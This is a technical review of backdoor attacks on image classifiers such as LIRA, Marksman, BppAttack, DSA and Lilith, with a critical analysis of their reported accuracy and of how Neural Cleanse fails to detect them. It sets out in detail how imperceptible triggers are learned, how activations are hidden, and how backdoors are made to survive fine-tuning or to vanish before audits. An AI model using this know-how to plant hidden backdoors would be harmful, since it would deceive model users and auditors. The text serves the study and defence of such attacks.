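The double bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change at any single pixel, so ε limits every pixel separately. Doan and colleagues set ε to 0.005. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the four-pixel strip (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1) could become (0.205, 0.695, 0.405, 0.095), but no pixel could change by more. An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255. On that scale 0.005 is about 1.3 levels, so a pixel in a saved file would change by at most one level.

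Doan and colleagues tried limits on trigger size from 0.001 to 0.1 and found no significant difference in performance. But 0.001 is a quarter of a brightness level, so saving the image as an ordinary file would erase the trigger by rounding. A trigger that small could work only if the attacker can pass unrounded pixel values directly to the classifier.

The training problem has two levels. On the upper level, the classifier f minimises

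α L(f(x), y) + β L(f(B(x)), c(y)),

summed over the training images. L is the cross-entropy loss, so the first term is the loss on clean images and the second is the loss on triggered ones. The weights α and β are both 0.5. On the lower level, the generator minimises

L(f(B(x)), c(y))

for that particular f, without exceeding ε. Every classifier thus has its own best generator, and the attacker looks for the classifier that does best when paired with it.

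LIRA's two-level problem has the same best solution as minimising one sum of losses over both networks together. The lower level minimises the same loss that appears as the second term of the upper level, and the first term doesn't involve the generator. The two levels do affect the order in which the networks train.

Doan and colleagues compare this training to a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes fake images and another is trained to detect them. The comparison is loose because both of LIRA's networks lower the loss on triggered images. They conflict indirectly, since each change to the generator gives the classifier new triggered images to learn, and adjusting to these can make it worse on clean ones. Training can also stall if the attack loss drops to zero too early.

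Their remedy is to change the triggers less often. During the first stage, the classifier trains for a whole epoch on triggers from a frozen generator, while a second copy of the generator learns from the changing classifier. At the end of the epoch, the updated copy replaces the frozen one. After 50 such epochs, clean accuracy on the harder datasets is still below an ordinary network's, as expected, since a clean network needs several hundred epochs on them. The attacker therefore freezes the generator permanently in the second stage and trains only the classifier. BackdoorBench's documentation for *attack.LIRA* lists the same two stages.

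In all-to-one attacks, LIRA's ASR rounded to 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. Input-Aware had already learned both the trigger function and the poisoned classifier in 2020, although Doan and colleagues believe that LIRA was the first attack to do so. LIRA's contribution is to limit how much the trigger can change each pixel.

LIRA also leaves out Input-Aware's diversity loss and cross-trigger mode. When Nguyen and Tran removed both, their generator produced the same pattern for every image. Doan and colleagues report that LIRA's noise varies from image to image, but its loss neither requires this nor prevents noise made for one image from triggering the backdoor on another.

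### Wasserstein Backdoor: hiding the activations as well

A triggered picture that looks unchanged may still produce unusual activations inside the network, and some defences search for these. Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, therefore add a penalty on the difference between the latent representations of clean and triggered images. The upper level stays as it was in LIRA. On the lower level, the generator now minimises

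L(f(B(x)), c(y)) + R,

where R is the distance between the two groups of activations. The classifier's own loss doesn't contain R, so here the two levels can't merge into one sum.

R is a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one group must move to turn it into the other, when they are paired to keep the movement as small as possible. Suppose each image produced just one activation. If three clean images give 1, 2 and 6, and their triggered versions give 3, 4 and 8, moving every point by 2 turns one group into the other, and the distance is 2. If the triggered versions give 6, 1 and 2 instead, the distance is zero, because the two groups contain the same numbers even though every image's activation has changed. Since the penalty compares groups, a triggered truck's activations don't have to resemble those of the clean truck it came from.

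In a successful all-to-one attack, this distance can't reach zero. The output layer computes the label from these activations alone, so if clean and triggered images had the same distribution of activations, the classifier would choose the target class equally often for both. On CIFAR-10 that would be about 10% of the time, but the attacker needs almost 100% on triggered images. An all-to-all attack doesn't have this problem, because the activations of triggered images from each class can match those of clean images from the next class.

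Defenders usually compare only images that the model has assigned to the same class. Doan and colleagues plotted the activations of such images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Clean and triggered images formed separate clusters without the penalty but were distributed similarly with it. The penalty evidently helped, even though its formula compares triggered images with clean images of every class.

Real latent representations contain many numbers (512 in these experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10), so the pairing with the smallest total distance is hard to find. It is easy to find when the points lie on a single line, because sorting both groups and pairing them in order is enough. The "sliced" Wasserstein distance therefore projects all the points onto many lines, measures the distance along each and combines the results. A reliable estimate typically needs 1,000 to 10,000 random lines. Doan and colleagues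 instead use one line per class, with its direction set by the output layer's weights for that class. In effect, their penalty compares the two groups' distributions of class scores.

Ten lines take much less computation than thousands, and in their tests the estimates also varied less. But ten lines can't cover 512 dimensions, so two groups could differ greatly in a direction perpendicular to all ten and still have a measured distance of zero. Doan and colleagues state a theorem that their measure is a valid distance. By the usual definition, a valid distance is zero only for identical groups, so the theorem can hold only under assumptions that exclude this case. A defender who examined the other directions might find differences that the penalty didn't reduce.

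Hiding the activations reduced attack success only slightly. With ε at 0.01, twice LIRA's limit, the ASR was 99% on all four datasets in all-to-one attacks. The largest drop was in the all-to-all attack on MNIST, where the ASR was 96%, compared with 99% for LIRA.

Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, pursue the same two aims but limit pixel changes more tightly. Their trigger changes fewer than 1% of the pixels, each by a magnitude of 1, whereas LIRA may change every pixel slightly. Their generator outputs the probabilities of a random noise pattern for each image, and training mixes the features of triggered images with those of clean ones.

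### Marksman: choosing the class at attack time

In all-to-one and all-to-all attacks, the attacker decides before training which label each triggered image will get. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, postpone that decision by giving the generator the desired class c as a second input:

B(c, x) = x + g(c, x), and f(B(c, x)) = c for every class c.

The attacker can then have the same truck classified as a frog one day and as a ship the next.

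Marksman's limit on the noise, ε, is 0.05, or nearly 13 of the 255 brightness levels, which is ten times LIRA's. The generator's loss also includes a term that falls as the noise gets larger, which pushes the noise toward the limit. Doan and colleagues added this term to prevent small, sparse patterns and spread the noise over the entire image. As in LIRA, the triggers used to train the classifier change only once an epoch.

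An attacker could try to get the same choice of classes by planting a separate fixed trigger for each one. Doan and colleagues built three attacks of this kind, using patches, reflections and WaNet warps. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the images poisoned, the patches had an ASR of 48.7% and the warps 30.8%, while Marksman reached 100%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the patches had an ASR of 0.3% and Marksman 99.9%. Raising the poisoning rate to 50% brought the patches to 99% on CIFAR-10 but lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for Marksman. The fixed triggers' low ASR at 10% makes sense, because the poisoned images have to be divided among all the triggers, and TinyImageNet needs 200 of them.

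The last of Salem and colleagues' three attacks could already reach any class from one model, because it gave its generator the target class. Doan and colleagues' description of Marksman as the first attack to do this is therefore too broad. Marksman does differ in using faint noise that depends on the image, where Salem and colleagues used visible patches chosen without regard to it.

In Marksman, the attacker has to train a classifier together with the generator, but doesn't have to control the victim's training. Doan and colleagues trained the generator with one classifier, froze the generator, and used it to poison the data for a second classifier, which they trained from scratch. The ASR was at least 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, even when the second classifier had a different architecture.

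They suspect that the generator has learned something close to adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the one they were made for. A reviewer of Input-Aware asked how much the backdoor adds, and the same question applies here. The transfer experiment can't isolate the backdoor's contribution, because the second classifier was also trained on triggered images.

### BppAttack: a fixed rule and harder training

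*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) does not use a generator. Its trigger is quantisation, which reduces the number of colours in the image, chosen because people are insensitive to small changes in colour depth. An ordinary image file uses 8 bits, or 256 levels, for each of red, green and blue. BppAttack rounds every value to the nearest of 2^d evenly spaced levels. The default d = 5 gives 32 levels, about 8.2 apart, so a value of 100 becomes 98.7 and 110 becomes 106.9.

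Rounding alone can turn a smooth sky into visible bands. Wang and colleagues therefore use dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. A flat area with a brightness of 103 becomes a fine, roughly even mixture of pixels at 98.7 and 106.9, which looks the same from a distance. Rounding alone moves a value by at most 4.1 levels, but dithering can double that at individual pixels, because a pixel may receive its neighbours' errors before it is rounded.

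The same rule applies to every image, but its effect depends on the image's original values, as with WaNet's warp. Wang and colleagues also adopt Input-Aware's non-reusability condition.

Such small changes are hard for a classifier to learn with the ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues use contrastive learning, which trains a network to give images of the same class similar internal representations and images of different classes dissimilar ones. They also train on adversarial examples. The attacker searches for a small change to a clean image that makes the classifier choose the target class, then uses the result as an example of an image that should not count as triggered. Like WaNet's noise mode, this is meant to make the network learn the intended trigger and nothing easier. When Wang and colleagues left out these adversarial examples, Neural Cleanse flagged the model.

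The ASR was at least 99.79% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA in all-to-one attacks. On CIFAR-10 it stayed high for d up to 6 and fell at d = 7, where the levels are two apart, so rounding changes a value by about one. LIRA's noise is about as small, yet it worked almost every time. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a learned trigger can be smaller than a fixed one and still work, because the generator can search for changes that the classifier responds to strongly.

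Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge another drawback of quantisation when they say that a defence based on colour depth could detect their attack. A triggered image has at most 32 different values in each colour channel, which anyone can count. A harmless image already saved with those 32 levels might also activate the backdoor.

### What the attacker fixes, learns and needs

The table compares these attacks with Input-Aware and WaNet. In every case the attacker trains the classifier and needs the image before making the trigger.

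| Attack | Learned along with the classifier | Fixed in advance | What limits the change | Also needed at attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware | The pattern generator | The rule that makes the mask | The mask | The generator and the masks |
| WaNet | Nothing | The warping field | The strength of the warp, about a quarter of a pixel on average | The warping field |
| LIRA | The noise generator | The limit ε | 0.005 at each pixel | The generator |
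| Wasserstein Backdoor | The noise generator | The limit ε | 0.01 at each pixel, plus a penalty on differences in activations | The generator |
| Marksman | A noise generator that takes the class as input | The limit ε | 0.05 at each pixel | The generator and the desired class |
| BppAttack | Nothing | The quantisation rule | The number of colour levels | The bit depth and dithering rule |

The last column also shows how much a defender would have to guess. BppAttack's secret is so small that a defender who suspected the attack could quantise some clean images at each of the seven possible bit depths and see whether their predicted classes changed. WaNet's secret is 32 random numbers, and for the attacks with a generator it is the weights of a whole network.

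### Attacks that simulate the victim's training

Two recent attacks adapt the two-level approach to attackers who can only poison the training data. Both learn the trigger at the upper level, guided by a model that the attacker trains locally at the lower level.

In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) aim for a revocable backdoor, which the attacker can remove after using it. They rely on machine unlearning, which updates a trained model to cancel the influence of particular training examples. Some services provide it to comply with privacy law. The attacker contributes altered images with their true labels, uses the backdoor, and then asks the service to unlearn some of those images. The goal is that an auditor who inspects the model afterwards finds no sign of the backdoor.

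Song and colleagues train the generator by simulating backdoor training and unlearning on a substitute model. In each round, they fix the generator, train a backdoored model and apply unlearning to it. They then adjust the generator so that its triggers work on the backdoored model but fail on the unlearned one. These goals conflict because a stronger backdoor is harder to erase, so the training procedure removes the part of each goal's adjustment that directly opposes the other's.

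Another term in their loss, relevant to the reviewer's objection to Input-Aware, penalises triggers that fool a clean model. This pushes the generator away from ordinary adversarial examples. If the term works as intended, the attack's success must come from the poisoned training.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Song and colleagues report an ASR comparable to that of established attacks. They say unlearning removes the backdoor "thoroughly", but in their list of contributions they claim only that unlearning significantly weakens or removes it. The method also depends on a service that keeps running the model and accepts deletion requests. A dishonest trainer who has handed over a finished model can't recall the customer's copy.

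Wang, Li and Wong (2026) have the opposite aim in *DSA*, a Density-aware Sample-specific Attack meant to survive a victim's attempts to repair the model. Victims often repair a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of clean images. Wang, Li and Wong argue that fine-tuning easily erases a backdoor whose triggered images lie among clean ones, so triggered images should lie where clean images are rare.

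Suppose that an ideal classifier has learned the exact proportions of labels in a dataset where 1% of the images are poisoned, and that a certain kind of image never belongs to the target class when clean. Where triggered and clean images are equally dense, each relative to its own total, the classifier gives the target class a probability of 1%. The probability reaches 50% only where triggered images are 99 times as dense as clean ones. Separating triggered images from clean ones therefore helps the attack succeed and protects clean accuracy. It should also make the backdoor last longer, because clean images provide little correction where there are hardly any of them.

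The lower level of DSA estimates the ratio between the two densities, and the upper level adjusts the generator, which can change each pixel by at most four brightness levels. Wang, Li and Wong compared DSA with six other attacks at poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%. They then applied feature shift tuning, the strongest of their three fine-tuning defences, using a set of clean images 2% the size of the poisoned dataset. The percentages below are ASRs after this tuning.

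| Dataset | DSA at 5%, 1% and 0.5% | Best other attack at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100, 96.7, 100 | 1.5, 0.2, 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8, 79.4, 60.2 | 13.8, 8.6, 5.2 |
| GTSRB | 52.2, 40.2, 71.3 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 55.8, 43.3, 31.5 | 6.8, 3.1, 1.3 |

Wang, Li and Wong summarise the advantage as 50 to 85 percentage points, but in these results it ranges from about 30 to almost 100. DSA clearly outlasts the others, but the reason is less certain. One term in its loss trains the trigger to make a clean classifier choose the target class, the reverse of Song and colleagues' penalty. Some of the ASR that remains after fine-tuning could therefore come from an adversarial effect that doesn't depend on the backdoor. The main comparison doesn't include the same triggers' ASR on an unpoisoned model, which would distinguish this effect from the backdoor's.

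In the same experiments, every attack had to work through the victim's ordinary training, and the results show how much BppAttack depends on control of training. Before any repair, BppAttack's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 98.3% with 5% of the images poisoned but only 12.8% with 1%, while DSA's was 100% at both rates.

LIRA is missing from this comparison. Wang, Li and Wong report its results separately because the usual poisoning rate doesn't apply to it. In LIRA's training, every image in a batch appears in both a clean and a triggered version, and the triggered version changes as the generator learns. One could call this a rate of 100%, since every image gets a trigger, or 50%, since half of the examples carry one. Neither figure measures how many altered images an attacker would have to add to someone else's dataset. Marksman's rates of 10% and 50% likewise describe the mixture of examples in training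 that the attacker runs.

Wang, Li and Wong found that SampDetox, a defence that detects and removes poisoned samples, reduced DSA's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 16.97%, so the backdoor failed about five times in six. This was still more than twice the ASR of the next most resistant attack, but it doesn't fit well with their conclusion that fine-tuning, pruning, detection and model inspection all fail to neutralise DSA.

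## Accuracy experiments: what the backdoor costs on clean images

For each attack, Nguyen and Tran report clean accuracy, the ASR, and accuracy on images that carry a wrong trigger. For Input-Aware, the wrong trigger is one generated for another image. For WaNet, it is the correct warp with random noise added. These are their all-to-one results, in percent:

| Attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy with a wrong trigger |
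|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware | MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| Input-Aware | CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| Input-Aware | GTSRB | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |
| WaNet | MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| WaNet | GTSRB | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
| WaNet | CelebA | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |

The CelebA entry is uncertain, because Nguyen and Tran give WaNet's clean accuracy as 78.99% in their table and 79.77% in their text.

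A backdoor can make the network less accurate on ordinary images, cause errors on images with a wrong trigger, or fail to work on images with the right one. A customer who never encounters a trigger notices only the drop in accuracy on ordinary images.

### Clean accuracy against a matched model

Nguyen and Tran say in both papers that their backdoored models classify clean images as accurately as benign models do. Neither results table includes a benign model trained the same way, so readers must look for a baseline elsewhere.

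For BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues trained clean networks with PreAct-ResNet18, the architecture that Nguyen and Tran used. These scored 93.65% on CIFAR-10 and 98.11% on GTSRB. Both backdoored models scored 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points higher. A backdoor is unlikely to improve a network, so most of the difference probably comes from differences in training. Nguyen and Tran trained Input-Aware for about 600 epochs, whereas BackdoorBench normally trains for 100.

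BackdoorBench's own WaNet and Input-Aware models are among the least accurate in its public results. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) traced this to the learning rate schedule. Nguyen and Tran cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, after every 100 epochs. BackdoorBench kept that schedule for these attacks but ended training at epoch 100, so it never cut the learning rate.

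To measure the effect of the unfinished schedule, Xu and colleagues trained a "never-poisoned twin" of the WaNet model in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. The twin reached 91.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the unfinished schedule and 94.18% with a learning rate that fell gradually until the end of training. Anyone who compared BackdoorBench's WaNet model with the 93.65% baseline would therefore attribute to the backdoor a loss of about two points that the schedule caused.

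Nguyen and Tran's WaNet model, at 94.15%, is almost as accurate as the properly trained clean model. In the BppAttack paper, Wang and colleagues report 94.88% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, which is 0.73 points above WaNet and 0.23 above Input-Aware. They also list a WaNet result, but its clean accuracy and attack success rate match Nguyen and Tran's to two decimal places, so they may have copied it. The clean and backdoored models in all these comparisons therefore probably come from different groups. The best estimate they support is that the backdoor lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by between 0 and 0.7 points.

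Chance could produce a difference of that size. Nguyen and Tran trained eight WaNet models, each with its own random warping field, and their accuracy on clean images averaged 94.42% with a spread of 0.08. Their ASR averaged 99.40% with a spread of 0.21, and their accuracy in noise mode averaged 93.16% with a spread of 0.43. But the model in the main results scored 94.15% on clean images, which is below the eight-model average by 0.27 points, more than three times the spread. Training runs evidently vary more than these eight did. Input-Aware has no repeated runs of this kind.

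Other experiments have found larger accuracy losses. Xu and colleagues compared BadNets models, trained with 10% of the images poisoned, with clean counterparts over eleven training runs, and the poisoned models were 2.06 points less accurate on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports that WaNet models were between 1.6 and 8.6 points less accurate than clean ones on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and less than one point less accurate on CelebA. A training schedule like BackdoorBench's could explain two or three points of the CIFAR-10 gap but is unlikely to explain eight. The small loss in the original WaNet paper may therefore depend on long training with settings that suit WaNet.

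A customer has no clean version of the model to compare with and can only check one accuracy figure against a threshold. A loss of half a percentage point is within the ordinary variation between training runs. Even a loss of two points would be hard to attribute to a backdoor, since a badly chosen training schedule can lower accuracy by as much.

### Errors on images with a wrong trigger

On CIFAR-10, Input-Aware's accuracy falls from 94.65% on clean images to 88.16% on images with another image's trigger, a loss of 6.5 points. It loses 4.3 points on MNIST and 2.5 on GTSRB. In noise mode, WaNet loses 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and at most 2.3 on the other datasets.

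Unlike WaNet's warps, Input-Aware's visible patterns can hide part of the object, so these figures don't show that WaNet's network is better at telling right triggers from wrong ones.

Input-Aware may lose the 6.5 points because another image's trigger sometimes activates the backdoor, or because the trigger's pattern covers part of the object and makes it harder to recognise. If all the extra errors were activations, another image's trigger would work about once in 15 tries. Counting the errors that went to the target class would separate the two causes, but Nguyen and Tran report only overall accuracy.

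The attacker can reduce these errors by training on more cross-trigger examples. The published model correctly classifies 88% of images with a wrong trigger. Nguyen and Tran reached 93% with a larger share of cross-trigger examples, which is almost as high as the accuracy on clean images.

This loss of accuracy rarely affects ordinary users, because an Input-Aware trigger ends up on an image it wasn't made for only if somebody puts it there. That person is most likely a defender who has caught a triggered image and tries its pattern on others. Cross-trigger accuracy matters mainly for that test and for searches for a shared trigger.

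### When the trigger is too faint

Nguyen and Tran varied WaNet's warping strength s and grid size k on CIFAR-10. The attack often failed when either was small. The ASR rose with both and then levelled off near 100%, while clean accuracy and noise-mode accuracy hardly changed throughout.

They explain the failure as label noise. If the warp is very weak, a triggered truck looks nearly the same as a clean truck, so the attacker has in effect put a wrong label on an ordinary image. Networks tolerate a modest share of wrong labels. With the default settings, a training image appears in clean mode seven times as often as in attack mode. If the network can't distinguish the two versions, it gets the lowest average loss by giving "truck" a probability of 87.5% and "airplane" 12.5%. It then predicts "truck" every time, so the backdoor never works and clean accuracy stays high.

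This explanation fits s better than k. WaNet's formula divides the random offsets by their average size, so a coarse grid moves its control points about as far as a fine one does. But with few control points, large parts of the image shift almost together, much as they do under random cropping. Random cropping trains the network to ignore such shifts, which is probably why a coarse warp makes a poor trigger.

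The attacker must also keep the warp hard to see. Nguyen and Tran judged it almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75, and their defaults of 4 and 0.5 are within that range. Wu and colleagues found that WaNet's ASR is high only once the grid size reaches a certain level.

In another experiment, Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The model classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and assigned 96% of the warped ones (48 of 50) to the target class. With so few images, the true rate for warped photographs is plausibly anywhere from about 86% to 99%. Still, the warp triggered the backdoor despite the distortions added by the camera. The attacker in this test only had to warp an image file and display it, which is easier than warping a real object.

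### When the target depends on the class

In the all-to-all attack, each class has to move to the next one:

| Attack | Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy with a wrong trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware | MNIST | 99.46 | 98.47 | 94.34 |
| Input-Aware | CIFAR-10 | 94.49 | 93.16 | 89.40 |
| Input-Aware | GTSRB | 98.93 | 98.13 | 94.29 |
| WaNet | MNIST | 99.44 | 95.90 | 94.34 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.43 | 93.36 | 91.47 |
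| WaNet | GTSRB | 99.39 | 98.31 | 98.96 |
| WaNet | CelebA | 78.73 | 78.58 | 76.12 |

Nguyen and Tran call the fall in ASR slight and attribute it to the changing target, but on CelebA the ASR drops from 99.33% to 78.58%. The trigger explains little of this drop, because an all-to-all attack also depends on recognising the correct class, which this network does for only 78.73% of clean CelebA images. The ASR is therefore about as high as could be expected.

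Clean accuracy is also the fairer baseline for the all-to-all backdoor's success rate on the other datasets. WaNet's success rate is 3.5 points below clean accuracy on MNIST, and every other shortfall is 1.3 points or less.

### Small images and similar networks

All these results come from images between 28 and 64 pixels wide. WaNet's default warp failed when Huang and colleagues used images 224 pixels wide. The type of network also matters. Nguyen and Tran used PreAct-ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the closely related ResNet18 for CelebA, and small networks of their own for MNIST. PreAct-ResNet18 and ResNet18 both have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Wu and colleagues found that, with 1% of the images poisoned, WaNet and BppAttack generally had a lower ASR on VGG-19 than on networks with such connections.

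Nguyen and Tran designed the attacks, chose the settings and ran the tests themselves. This is a reasonable way to show what a capable attacker can achieve, since a real attacker would tune the attack too. But the results are a poor guide to how often the attack would work on the first attempt with a new dataset and network.

### Triggers that the network never met in training

The tests with wrong triggers are also relevant to a stronger claim, that the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger. Nguyen and Tran wanted each of Input-Aware's triggers to work on only one image, and said that noise mode would guarantee that WaNet's warp was unique. Experiments with simpler attacks give reason to doubt the stronger claim. Wu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on a BadNets stamp in the top left corner and found that a stamp in the top right corner could also activate the backdoor, but stamps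 in the bottom corners could not. They did not find this pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack around this effect. The attacker poisons the victim's training data with a single trigger and later uses a family of other triggers that were absent from that data. The attacker first uses a substitute model to look for a training trigger that makes the latent representations of triggered images cluster tightly, well inside the target class. The attacker then keeps only the new triggers whose representations stay close to that cluster.

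Suppose that at the centre of the cluster the target class's score is higher than every other score by γ, and that no score changes by more than L per unit of distance. The target's score can then fall by L per unit while another class's score rises by L, so the lead shrinks by at most 2L per unit. Every representation within a distance of γ/(2L) from the centre therefore still gets the target class. With a lead of 6 and L equal to 1, that distance is 3. Two triggers that look quite different can both produce representations within this distance.

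With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a ResNet-18 victim was 1.1 points less accurate on clean images than a benign model trained in the same way. The training trigger had an ASR of 99.5%, and the unseen triggers had 97.1%. Triggers drawn at random from the same restricted range of patterns had an ASR of 75.0%, which rose to 93.5% after the attacker discarded those whose representations deviated. Patterns from outside the range had an ASR of 10.1%.

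That last figure, which Feng and colleagues treat as chance level, is higher than their definition of ASR would suggest. The definition excludes images that already belong to the target class, and a trigger with no effect should score below 1% on the rest. Either these patterns damage the images badly enough to reduce the network's predictions to chance, or the test included the target class's own images, which make up a tenth of CIFAR-10. In both cases, the figure is far below 97.1%.

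In Lilith, the attacker designs the training trigger so that other triggers will also activate the backdoor. Feng and colleagues compared Lilith with other attacks, including Input-Aware and WaNet, and most of these lost more of their ASR on unseen triggers. The researchers caution that attacks like Input-Aware and WaNet already use varied triggers in training or need more control over training. A backdoor can therefore respond to a broad family of triggers, but the extent varies between attacks.

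In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that backdoor training inevitably creates such alternative triggers. They define the "backdoor direction" as the difference between the average latent representations of clean and triggered images. For each image, they then search for a small pixel change that both raises the target class's probability and moves the representation in that direction. They tested BadNets, WaNet, Input-Aware and a blended trigger, and report that these changes still succeeded more than 90% of the time after defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance.

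These alternative triggers are hard to tell from ordinary adversarial examples, which an attacker can also find for a clean network. Abad and colleagues distinguish theirs by showing that they follow the backdoor direction. But they also observe that this direction mainly raises the target class's score, so almost any change that pushes an image towards the target class should follow it to some extent. At one point they define the backdoor region as every representation that the network assigns to the target class, which would include those of ordinary aeroplanes. Running the same search on a clean network, with the same limit on pixel changes, would give a baseline to subtract from the backdoored network's success rate.

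Lilith is better evidence that a test with wrong triggers can't establish that a backdoor needs an exact match. Its backdoor ignored one set of unfamiliar patterns but responded to another, so a tester who had tried only the first set would have concluded that it responded only to its own trigger. Input-Aware's cross-trigger test takes its wrong triggers from the generator that supplied them in training, so it has the same weakness as WaNet's noise-mode test. A second generator, trained separately with another classifier, would supply unfamiliar triggers.

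## Trigger-inversion experiments: why a search for one shared trigger fails

A customer who receives only a finished model has no trigger to test and has to search for one. Trigger inversion does this using the model's weights and a small set of clean images. Neural Cleanse, the first inversion method that could detect backdoored models, relies on one small patch activating the backdoor on every image. Nguyen and Tran ran it on models backdoored with Input-Aware and WaNet, and it flagged neither. Later methods search for other features that triggered images might share.

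### How Neural Cleanse scores a model

Neural Cleanse takes the blending formula of BadNets and treats the mask m and the pattern p as unknowns. For each class c, it looks for the pair that minimises

L(f(x(1 − m) + pm), c) + λ‖m‖,

averaged over the clean images x. The first term, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the model assigns the blended images to class c. In the second term, ‖m‖ is the size of the mask, the sum of its values, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The search blends a trial mask and pattern into the images, adjusts both to lower the total, and repeats. It also adjusts λ along the way, so that the mask shrinks without the trigger ceasing to work. All the images share one m and one p.

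Trigger inversion always finds a pattern, because covering a picture completely with an aeroplane will make any model classify it as "airplane". When Nguyen and Tran ran it on a clean CIFAR-10 model, the pattern for that class was shaped like an aeroplane and was big enough to overwrite the picture. In a BadNets model, the stamped patch gives the network a shortcut, so the target class needs a much smaller mask than the other classes do.

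The anomaly index measures how much smaller one class's recovered mask is than the others. In an invented example, a model has ten classes. Nine of the recovered masks have sizes 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64 and 65, and the tenth has size 12. The median of all ten is 60.5. Nine masks differ from it by between 0.5 and 4.5, and the tenth differs by 48.5. The median of these ten differences, called the median absolute deviation, is 2. Neural Cleanse multiplies it by 1.4826 to get 2.965, because this scaling makes it match the standard deviation when values follow a bell curve. The tenth class's index is therefore 48.5 / 2.965 = 16.4. Neural Cleanse flags a model if an unusually small mask has an index above 2, so it flags this one by a wide margin. If the tenth mask had size 57, both medians would stay the same, its index would be 3.5 / 2.965 = 1.2, and the model would pass.

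Medians suit this job because one extreme value hardly changes them. With the mean and standard deviation, the mask of size 12 would increase the standard deviation used to score it, so it would score only about 3.

The threshold of 2 is fairly low. If the mask sizes of clean models followed a bell curve, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, and roughly one in five clean ten-class models would raise a false alarm. A backdoored model that stays below 2 has therefore passed a fairly sensitive test.

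### Why one pattern cannot reproduce either trigger

The four-pixel strips used earlier to illustrate Input-Aware also show why the search fails. Each strip's ending activates the backdoor only on that strip, so a search over the last two pixels cannot find one ending that works on every strip unless the network also responds to some third ending that was not used in training.

A shared trigger does exist if the mask may cover the whole picture. Replacing all four pixels with (0.2, 0.7, 1, 0), which is the first strip with its own trigger, gives the target class every time, because none of the original picture is left. But this mask has size 4, the largest possible. It is as large as the mask that pastes a whole aeroplane over a picture, so the target class doesn't stand out from the others. Nguyen and Tran similarly explain that Input-Aware passes because its trigger varies from image to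 image, so no small pattern can activate the attack on all of them.

WaNet is different because one warping field works on every image. The search still fails, because a mask and a pattern cannot reproduce a warp. Blending with mask value m and pattern value p changes a pixel with a brightness of 100 to 100 + m(p − 100), regardless of the surrounding pixels. In the earlier WaNet example, the same warp raised or lowered such a pixel by 10, depending on its right-hand neighbour. A single m and p cannot do both, so the best compromise over many images is to leave the pixel unchanged.

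In Nguyen and Tran's tests, models backdoored with either attack scored below the detection threshold on every dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the WaNet models even scored lower than the clean ones. The CelebA results are hard to interpret because the patterns recovered from clean and backdoored models alike were sparse and tiny.

Both attacks also passed in the all-to-all setting, but this is weaker evidence because it can't show that input-dependent triggers made the difference. An all-to-all backdoor sends triggered images to many different classes, so no pattern can send them all to one class by activating the backdoor. The same is true when the trigger is an ordinary BadNets stamp.

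### What happens without the wrong-trigger training

These arguments show that Neural Cleanse can't reproduce the attackers' triggers, but the network might still respond to a simpler trigger that the search could find instead. Nguyen and Tran's experiments with parts of the training removed address this possibility directly.

One experiment trained an Input-Aware model on CIFAR-10 without the cross-trigger mode but with the diversity loss, which still pushed the generator to make a different trigger for each image. Clean accuracy and ASR were as good as with the cross-trigger mode, but accuracy on images with another image's trigger fell to about 10%. One test image in ten shows an airplane, so this is the accuracy to expect if every trigger made the model classify every image as "airplane". Neural Cleanse gave the model an anomaly index of 9.43 and flagged it.

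Making the triggers look different was thus not enough to defeat the search. The network also had to learn to reject triggers made for other images. This seems to conflict with Salem and colleagues' report that their random patches got past Neural Cleanse, even though each patch works on any image. However, their patches also varied in position, which may have made the search harder, and Nguyen and Tran report the result for only one model without cross-trigger training. It remains unclear how far variety alone can protect a backdoor.

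WaNet's noise mode made a similar difference. Models trained without it still had high clean accuracy and ASR, but Neural Cleanse flagged them because the pattern it recovered for the target class was only a few scattered points, far smaller than the aeroplane shape it recovered from the clean model. Nguyen and Tran take these points as evidence that networks trained without noise mode learn artefacts instead of the warp. With noise mode on, the recovered patterns were denser and resembled those of clean models. The same thing happened on MNIST and GTSRB, and with a different target class, so the result does not depend on a single training run.

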